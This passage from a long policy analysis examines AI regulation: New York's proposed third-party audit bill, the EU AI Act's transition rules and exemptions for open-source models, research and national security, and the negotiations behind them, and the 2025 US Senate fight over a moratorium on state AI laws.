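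The benefits may extend beyond Illinois. If a company uses one safety framework nationwide, an Illinois auditor will check the same promises it made in New York. But the audit is narrower than the one in the first version of the RAISE Act. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's auditors would also have checked compliance with standards set by law, including the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

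Illinois is weaker evidence that a legislature can restore a duty it dropped, because its lawmakers were negotiating with a different governor and had not promised to keep their bill close to California's. New York's sponsors have to negotiate with the same governor who insisted on California's text.

Gounardes tried anyway, introducing S10373 on May 15, 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amending law. The bill would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier" (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. The developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result. From 2029, it could use only verifiers accredited by the new state office.

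In late July, FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) listed the bill as still in its first Senate committee, with no recorded votes. The New York State Assembly (2026) printed a bill with the same title on July 29 and sent it to committee. If neither bill passes by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Even if both chambers approve the audit then, Hochul or her successor could ask for another chapter amendment.

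## The EU AI Act: transition rules for models and systems already on the market

Article 111 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for models and systems that were already on the market when the act's duties began. In 2026, two years after adopting the act, EU legislators passed an amending regulation, known as the "omnibus", to change the act's timetable. The omnibus rewrote part of Article 111.

Under the consolidated text of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the treatment of an older product depends on what kind of product it is.

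| Product | On the EU market before | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | August 2, 2025 | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Must mark its output by December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
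| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Same dates as the two rows above | Must comply by August 2, 2030 |
| Component of the EU's own large databases | August 2, 2027 | Must comply by December 31, 2030 |

The December 31, 2030 deadline applies to the EU's own databases, such as the Schengen Information System that border guards use. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, instead gives it as the deadline for systems used by public authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August and December 2030 separately.

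Generators get a short extension, but only for the duty to mark output in a machine-readable way. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, however old the system is. The exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't cover practices that the act bans outright, such as social scoring.

### General-purpose models before and after August 2, 2025

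The rules for general-purpose models cover far more developers than the California and New York laws do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in the two state laws. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has heavier duties, which include protecting it against theft.

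OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so both companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cut-off, and its duties for that model therefore seem to have applied immediately. The cut-off applies to a model's first supply on the EU market. A developer that launched a model in the United States in July 2025 but in Europe in September would have missed it.

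The omnibus did not change this rule. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) reports that in July 2025 governments and EU institutions were discussing whether to postpone the duties for models as well. The law firm thought a delay reasonable because the Commission's guidance was due only about two weeks before the duties began. The duties still took effect on schedule.

### When an updated model counts as the old one

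Developers often update their models, and Article 111 does not specify whether an updated version counts as placed on the market when the original was. Simmons & Simmons argued that every version based on an older model should get the same extra time to comply. Otherwise, a retailer that adjusted a few parameters for its customer-service chatbot might have to document the model before its original developer had to.

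The Commission's guidelines, published later that month, largely settle the matter by defining a model by its pre-training run, so anything the same developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

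Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and put it on the EU market in July 2025. A third of that is 2 × 10^24. Four things could happen to the model in 2026:

- The developer spends another 2.4 × 10^24 operations improving it and releases the result under a new name. This is still the July 2025 model, with duties from August 2027.
- The developer starts a new pre-training run. The result is a new model, with duties from the day of its release.
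- An outside company fine-tunes the model with 6 × 10^23 operations, a tenth of the original. It takes on no duties as a model provider.
- An outside company fine-tunes it with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 40 percent. It has duties from the day it releases its version, limited to the modification.

The first and last cases involve the same amount of extra training, but only the outside company has immediate duties. The Commission's earlier working paper allowed that a developer's own modifications might create a new model, but the final version ruled this out, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025).

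The change matters because developers now do much of their training after the pre-training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an upgrade of Opus 4, on August 5, 2025, three days after the cut-off. If both models came from the same pre-training run, Opus 4.1 presumably shares Opus 4's 2027 deadline. The same could apply to GPT-5 if OpenAI built it on a pre-training run already used for an earlier product. Outsiders often can't check this, because developers seldom disclose which run a model came from.

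The broad definition also burdens developers. Those with models above 10^25 operations must keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, and they can't end that duty by giving the next version a new name. However, the guidelines are not binding. The Commission wrote its definition to explain these continuing duties, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a much-improved model counts as new under Article 111.

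### What developers of older models have to do

Some of the duties concern past events. A developer may have no record of which websites it copied in 2022, or may have trained on material that a proper copyright policy would have excluded. To remove that material's influence, the developer would have to retrain the model or use "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining can cost tens of millions of dollars, and unlearning is unreliable.

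Orrick reports that the Commission doesn't require either where it is not feasible. A developer that lacks some of the required information must disclose and justify the gap. PPC Land notes that the Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline.

This is close to the narrow excuse that the fairness argument supports best, since it covers only what a developer can no longer do. The two extra years are harder to justify as a matter of fairness. Developers can still test older models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, yet Article 111 postpones these duties along with the paperwork. A developer that had to do all of this for its new models from August 2025 could probably have extended it to the older ones at modest cost.

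### A year of duties without fines

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out three dates. Duties began for new models in August 2025, the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and older models must comply by August 2027. The Commission could not fine any developer of a general-purpose model before August 2, 2026. This delay in enforcement is separate from the extra time for older models, though both are sometimes called grace periods.

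If GPT-5 counts as a new model, OpenAI had legal duties covering it for almost a year before the Commission could punish a breach. OpenAI has no such duties for o3 until August 2027.

The duties had some effect even without fines. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations had to notify the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules. Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties might sue over non-compliant models from the first day the duties applied. Developers of older models did not face this risk under the act because they were not yet breaking any of its rules.

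The AI Office was even more lenient toward companies that had signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing ways to comply. The European Commission said that, until the end of the year, the office would assume good faith if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, and would help it comply.

European legislators delayed fines for all developers by a year. The maximum is now 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million. California's legislators permanently weakened their penalty, and the maximum for a large developer there is $1 million per violation.

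### A moving cut-off date for high-risk systems

High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers systems for uses the act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The other covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Providers of both will have to manage risks such as bias and poor accuracy, document their systems and show that the systems meet the act's requirements before selling them.

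The omnibus replaced the fixed cut-off date of August 2, 2026 with the date on which the duties start. For listed uses, this postponed the cut-off by 16 months, as long as the duties were postponed. For regulated products, the cut-off was postponed by 24 months and the duties by only 12, because the duties were originally due in August 2027, a year after the old cut-off. The new wording removed that one-year gap, which benefits providers.

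A medical device with an AI component that a company first sells in March 2027 would have missed the original exemption's cutoff by seven months. The new wording moves the cutoff to more than a year after that sale, so the company may never have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties for the device.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the systems this affects, but the number depends heavily on how fast the market grows. If the number of high-risk designs on the market doubled every year and no provider withdrew any, a 16-month delay would multiply the number of exempt designs by about 2.5, and a 24-month delay would multiply it by four. The delay would add few exempt designs if the market had stopped growing.

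One lawful sale before the cut-off date also protects later units of the same type and model, which need no new certification. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so a machine that leaves the factory after a new rule takes effect must comply even if older copies are in use.

The protection for later units appears only in the preamble to the 2026 regulation. Courts use preambles to interpret EU laws, but a preamble can't override the articles. The preamble's language also fits physical products better than software. A company that runs a program on its own servers and sells access to it doesn't obviously supply separate units, though it could argue that every new customer receives the same type and model.

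A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. The preamble to the 2024 act equates this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. It is hard to judge whether a change to an older system was planned for, because most older systems never had such an assessment. A new purpose should be easier to recognize. Only changes made after the cut-off date count, so a provider can redesign its system before then without losing the exemption.

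### A hiring tool launched before and after the cut-off

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their résumés. Recruitment is a listed use, so the cut-off is December 2, 2027. The company first supplies the tool to an employer in the EU on November 2, 2027, and a competitor launches an identical tool on January 2, 2028.

| Event | Launched November 2, 2027 | Launched January 2, 2028 |
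|---|---|---|
| First sale | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
| Sale to 200 more private employers in 2029, same design | Still exempt | Covered |
| New colors and faster loading | Almost certainly still exempt | Covered |
| New function that recommends whom to dismiss | Covered from then on | Covered |
| Tool intended for city governments | Must comply by August 2, 2030 | Covered from the start |

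Employers that use the first tool are also exempt from the AI Act's duties on matters such as human oversight, because the exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes companies using a system. Applicants keep their rights under discrimination and data protection law, but neither the seller nor the employer has to prepare the records that the act would have required, so an applicant who suspects bias may find it harder to prove.

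Under the original wording, both tools would have come after the cut-off, so the high-risk duties would have applied to both from the first sale. The omnibus therefore gave the November tool much more than a 16-month delay.

The maker of an exempt tool can't make major improvements without risking the exemption. If it rushes an unfinished version to one employer in November to beat the deadline, adding a new ranking method in January could end the exemption. This makes a rush less attractive for software than for a power plant, which can run for decades as built. If the tool relies on another developer's language model and that developer withdraws the model, replacing it could change how the tool ranks people, and a regulator might well consider that change significant.

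The act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions. The ban probably covers recruitment, so it would apply to a tool that claimed to read applicants' emotions from video interviews, even if the tool launched before that date.

### The argument over the "loophole"

Critics raised these problems before the omnibus became law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview with Soares. He warned that it encouraged companies to launch systems early, especially the riskiest ones, which carry the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027, for example, might stay outside the act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying,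 expected that a large share of the high-risk systems launched by then would never have to comply. His prediction depends on how often providers redesign their products, and he gave no figures for that.

The European Union officially justified the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies could not yet tell how to comply. The act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into technical specifications. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the law. Without one, it must work out for itself, for example, how accurate a hiring tool has to be, and it risks a fine if a regulator disagrees. The EU also warned in the regulation's preamble that keeping the old dates risked significantly higher costs.

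Mark Weir of the security company Check Point made the same argument in ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*, saying that even well-intentioned companies struggle to apply broad principles consistently without clear guidance. Caroli (2026) also accepts the problem in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writing that the old timetable was widely considered "unworkable for industry". Her criticism of the exemption is therefore compatible with support for a delay.

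Late standards justify postponing the duties, but not moving the cut-off date. Legislators could have started the duties in December 2027 and kept the cut-off at August 2, 2026. A company that launched a hiring tool in between would then have had until December 2027 to bring it into line, using the standards if they arrived in time. It would have had to design the tool before the standards existed and perhaps rebuild it later, but it would have known from the start that the duties were coming, and adapting software often costs less than adapting a factory. A further transition period of a year or two could have covered the difficult cases.

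ITPro reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, said the omnibus made innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety". This is fair for most of the high-risk duties, which will be much the same in 2027 as they would have been in 2026. But the omnibus reduces protection for people who apply for jobs through a system that the new cut-off exempts.

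Some critics wanted the omnibus to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly postponed those demands. The later dates mostly benefit companies that can launch before them, and do little for a company planning a new product for 2029.

### What the postponement was traded for

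Postponing the high-risk duties was the omnibus's central purpose, not a concession needed to win votes, and both the Parliament and the Council had included the delay in their negotiating positions. According to Soares, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with nongovernmental organizations. These figures measure access to the Commission, not whether that access changed the text.

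The hardest bargaining was over the Parliament's proposal to remove AI in machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the act's direct requirements and leave it to the safety laws for each product. Caroli reports that this dispute nearly ended the talks about a week before negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. They faced a deadline of August 2, when the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun without a new law.

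The final regulation moves only machinery out, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. If it does so on time, machinery makers will face similar duties on the same date as makers of other products. The machinery carve-out is the closest thing in the omnibus to a saving amendment, though nobody tested whether the deal would have failed without it. Legislators also made the act stricter in one respect by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

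The omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, since the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone in 2027. Because the exemption cut-off now moves with the date the duties start, each further month of delay would also exempt another month of new designs.

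## The EU AI Act: exemptions for open-source models, research and national security

The 2026 omnibus changed when the AI Act's duties begin. Legislators had settled the final form of the act's exemptions for open-source models, research and national security between November 2023 and February 2024. In those same months, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for AI models out of the act.

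### Three governments against binding rules for models

The European Parliament wanted the act to regulate foundation models, the large models such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. On November 18, 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated a paper opposing this, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would have to publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, and would otherwise follow codes of conduct. The EU would consider sanctions only if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The governments also opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. They did not ask for an exemption for open-source models or national security.

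The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the act in the Council. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on November 21 that binding rules for foundation models were unlikely to get the required majority there. But the Parliament also had to approve the act, and it was united in wanting binding rules, according to Bertuzzi (2024). Its members would not accept a law that exempted the most powerful models and left the whole burden to the smaller companies that build on them.

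### How the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments. On November 28, it sent their ambassadors a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The European Commission had a revised text ready by December 6, the day the final talks began. That text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), soon leaked.

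| Subject | Presidency draft, November 28 | Commission text, December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Model with 10,000 business users in the EU | Also presumed to pose systemic risk | No such presumption |
| Standardized evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
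| Adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave) | Not required | Only models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Governments asked whether they could accept an exemption | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |

The heavier tier became stricter over those eight days, while the lighter tier became easier to comply with. It is unclear who asked for the lower threshold, but it served the Parliament's aim of covering the leading models. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model on the market in 2023, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. The test based on business users might still have covered GPT-4.

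Google (2023) lobbied against using compute, user numbers or training data to define a stricter tier. It wanted the tier to depend on tests of what a model can do, with voluntary codes setting the details. The final act partly follows this idea, because capability is the legal criterion and training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (EU AI Act, *Recital 111*).

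Negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours of talks that lasted more than 37. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach had prevailed. The act kept the codes that the three governments wanted, but as a way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties. The act's first year, which has no fines, also resembles the initial period without sanctions that the governments had requested, though the new AI Office needed time to prepare anyway.

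### From the December deal to a unanimous vote

France kept resisting after the December agreement. Bertuzzi reports that it tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to change or reject the deal. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January 2024, asked governments to accept or reject the text as it stood, because reopening it could have lost the Parliament's support.

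Germany decided the matter in the last week of January. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, opposed the deal but was isolated in the governing coalition and gave way. Italy did not want a dispute over AI while it chaired the G7. Blocking the act required at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France and Italy together had about 28 percent, so without Germany they would have needed at least two more governments representing about another 7 percent. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry criticized the text, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement.

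On February 2, the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, called this outcome "by no means a foregone conclusion". France attached conditions, asking the EU to balance transparency with business secrecy and to avoid too much administration for high-risk systems (Insurance Journal, 2024). France also wanted the EU to reassess the threshold for systemic risk. These requests concerned how the EU would carry out the act and did not change the exemptions or the threshold.

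France had still not obtained a higher threshold two years later. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that governments and experts had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The December text lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

### Which exemptions the act needed to pass

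The national security exemption is the most likely of the three to have been necessary. The Council included it in the negotiating position it adopted in November 2022 because several governments wanted it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes in which France's representative said that month that the exclusion of security and defense had to be kept "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France's position.

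Those nine countries have more than 40 percent of the EU's population, enough to block the act. The minutes do not prove they would have, but a source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the hardest fights and that the Parliament had lost it. The Parliament got binding rules for models and gave way on security, which may have been a trade, although negotiators settled the two issues on different days.

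There is less evidence that the act needed the open-source exemption. The presidency asked governments whether they "could accept" it, which suggests the request came from outside the Council. France may still have valued it because of Mistral AI, a French startup that had released its first models openly. The exemption for research before release was already in the presidency's November draft, and open-source developers had asked for it, so it was probably uncontroversial.

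### Mistral and its deal with Microsoft

Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied their governments during the negotiations. According to RTÉ, Mistral argued privately that overly strict rules would make it harder for European startups to compete with large American companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, said Mistral had also warned that it would have to work with companies like Microsoft if it did not get its way.

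In late February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The Next Web's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to 'decisive influence'* (2024) reports that Microsoft would invest €15 million, give Mistral access to its supercomputers and offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers. The Associated Press' *Microsoft's tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024) reports that the Commission said it would look into the deal.

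Zenner said he was "extremely furious", because France had spent months arguing that European companies should be able to grow without American or Chinese help. He said Mistral "got all their wishes" and joined Microsoft anyway (Computing's *Critics furious about Microsoft-Mistral AI partnership*). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the deal showed the Parliament had been right not to weaken the rules for models with systemic risk.

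Benifei's account fits the text better, since the French government had opposed binding rules for models and the act contains them. Mistral's deal with Microsoft weakens the company's argument that lighter rules would keep it independent, but it does not show that the company was insincere, because a startup might need Microsoft's computers and customers under any rules. Mistral also did not release the weights of its new flagship model, Mistral Large, so the open-source exemption did not cover the product at the center of the partnership.

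### What open-source developers are excused from

The act treats open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications, differently from the general-purpose models they are built on. Under the current rule, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act does not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, falls under a banned practice or is subject to transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI.

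The exemption for open-source models is narrower. To qualify, the developer must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

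A developer who makes money from the model also loses the exemption. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) criticizes a similar condition in the rules for other open-source AI products. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain which activities count as monetization. Orrick notes that they also allow a licence to restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

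Suppose a startup trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes it for free under an open licence, but also sells access to a copy on its own servers. The startup can argue that it still qualifies for the open-source exemption because the paid service is optional. A regulator might disagree, because the act's preamble counts paid support and services offered through a software platform as possible forms of monetization. If the startup required large companies to buy a licence, it would clearly lose the exemption. If it had used 2 × 10^25 operations, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the heavier duties would apply even if the model were free.

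Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) objects that the exemption lets open models be less transparent than closed ones. Open Future, which promotes open technology, had supported two tiers of duties but saw no need for a further exemption, because any well-run open project should document its work anyway. It warned that companies might adopt open licences just to avoid the paperwork. That seems unlikely for a company that earns its income by selling access to a model, since it would have to give the model away to avoid a modest amount of documentation. The exemption is more tempting for a developer that already planned to publish its model.

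Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies have relied on the exemption since the duties began in August 2025. Developers do not have to apply for it, and the documentation they would otherwise prepare goes to business customers and, on request, to the AI Office, so the public would seldom notice that it was missing. A developer without documentation might also be using the extra time allowed for older models, or breaking the rules during the year without fines. A developer's statement that it relies on the exemption would be better evidence, as would an AI Office decision accepting or rejecting such a claim.

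### Research and testing before release

The act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that developers create and use solely for scientific research and development, for as long as that remains their only purpose. The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. It includes work by companies that intend to sell the result.

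Suppose a university develops software that ranks emergency patients by urgency and tests it on last year's records. This is research before release, so the act does not apply. If a hospital then tries the software on patients as they arrive, that is a real-world test, which the exemption for pre-release research does not cover. The university could argue that it is still only doing research, but once nurses use the rankings to decide whom to treat first, the software also serves patient care.

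The exemption is less clear for the largest models, because some of their risks arise before release. A developer might use a new model internally for months, and thieves could steal its weights during that time. The December text expanded the risks that developers of systemic-risk models must assess to include those from a model's development. It also required them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model would cross the threshold, instead of waiting until it had. The Commission's guidelines confirm that notification may be due before training ends. But Orrick found that they don't significantly explain which other duties apply during development, although the Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this.

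### Military, defense and national security

The act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption therefore applies to a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as to the service itself. It mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model commercially probably still has obligations for that model even if an army also buys it.

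The national security exemption depends on the word "exclusively". If an interior ministry buys software that searches camera footage for faces, and its intelligence service uses it only to find foreign spies, the act does not apply. If the ministry then lets the ordinary police use the same software to look for burglary suspects, it also serves law enforcement, so the supplier must meet the act's requirements and the police must follow its rules on facial recognition. The intelligence service's own searches remain exempt.

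Terrorism is a harder case because it can threaten both national security, which the act exempts, and public security, which it covers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, examines this problem in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes a serious present or foreseeable threat to the state from the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. A supplier cannot easily apply that test when it sells a product. Vogiatzoglou expects that companies serving both markets would have to build two versions, one of which complies with the act, and that a version only for national security might not be profitable.

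Civil society groups mainly object that governments could easily stretch the national security exemption. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned of a "huge regulatory gap" before the final talks began. Maggiore and colleagues give the example of police who cite national security to monitor a climate protest with AI. If that claim held, the act's registration and authorization requirements would not apply.

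The governments defend the exemption legally by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. The act also states that it does not affect this power. This is a strong reason to exempt state agencies' own activities, but a weaker one for exempting private suppliers. In a 2020 case about data that telecommunications companies had to keep, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies on grounds of national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption conflicts with that ruling. The governments could reply that EU legislators may choose not to regulate these suppliers, which differs from a single government claiming to be exempt from an existing EU law. The court has not yet decided this question.

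National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what governments can do, as does EU data protection law when an agency's data come from private companies. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that, because of these laws, he expected the exemptions to have little effect in practice. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, replied that oversight under these laws usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Without the exemptions, the AI Act's duties would apply before anyone used the system.

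Hungary may become an early test of the national security exemption. In 2025, it made taking part in Pride events a crime and allowed facial recognition to identify protesters, which may breach the act's ban on most real-time identification in public places. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not invoked the exemption, and three civil liberties groups were urging the Commission to take legal action. If Hungary did invoke it, the Commission would have to argue that a peaceful march does not threaten the state.

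## The federal moratorium on state AI laws: carve-outs that did not win the votes

Supporters of regulation in Maine, California, New York and the EU had to decide how far to weaken their own bills, but in the US Congress in 2025 it was opponents of regulation who needed votes. These opponents wanted preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, so each concession they made left more state law in force.

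### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The proposal began in the House of Representatives as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quotes a version that would have stopped states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. Before the House voted, the drafters exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

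Senate Republicans planned to use reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a provision can stay in such a bill only if it has more than an incidental effect on the federal budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. Insurance Journal reported that his first version would have excluded states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband program. In late June, he limited the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The text that the Senate's parliamentarian approved called the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025).

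Cruz thus avoided the 60-vote requirement, but he gave Republicans who valued the broadband program a reason to oppose him. They had grounds to doubt that states would risk only the new money. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department take back earlier broadband grants from any state that accepted the new money and then broke the terms, even unintentionally. If Congress had split both the earlier grants and the new money equally among the 50 states, each state would have risked about $849 million to get $10 million. According to Axios, Cruz's office maintained that states that regulated AI would lose only access to the $500 million in new money.

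### The deal with Blackburn

Senators could remove the provision by a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so the Democrats and their independent allies, voting together, needed four Republicans to join them. Axios reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri was planning an amendment to remove it by June 9, and Susan Collins of Maine later cosponsored one. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also criticized the provision but was willing to bargain, which made her the kind of opponent a sponsor short of votes should concentrate on.

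On June 29, Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted some state laws on online child safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Tennessee has a law of the last kind, the ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Blackburn said she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

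### How one condition could cancel the carve-outs

To qualify, a state law had to be "generally applicable" and address AI without "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text listed child safety and likeness laws only as examples of generally applicable laws.

Suppose one state bans the sale of recordings that imitate a singer without permission, whether a human impersonator or a computer made them. Another state bans software that clones singers' voices. The first law treats AI like any other method and might well pass both tests. The burden of the second falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find it disproportionate. But legislators worried about AI tend to write laws of the second kind. Arnold and Bullock concluded in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), a commentary published the night the text appeared, that the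 ELVIS Act would probably lose its protection for this reason.

A court might instead have applied the burden test only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely, partly because a comma separated the test from the list. The version of the text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a statement by the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has no comma there. Arnold and Bullock's stronger argument was that common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so the test would have had little purpose if it applied only to common law.

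The new burden test also put generally applicable laws at risk. Cruz's previous draft exempted them regardless of how much they burdened AI, but under the compromise, a general law on data protection or facial recognition could lose its exemption. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal as simply adding a few named examples to the existing exemption. The compromise did add these, but it also added the burden test, and R Street acknowledged that critics feared the test would undercut the examples.

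According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 organizations objected that states would have to prove their laws imposed no such burden. The clause does not assign the burden of proof, though courts often place it on the party that claims an exemption. Bullock and Arnold also expected that companies could sue states directly to stop enforcement. A state might therefore have spent years in court defending a law that Blackburn believed she had protected.

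### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. Songwriters rejected it despite the likeness exemption, saying in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. Axios reported that other critics focused on the burden test.

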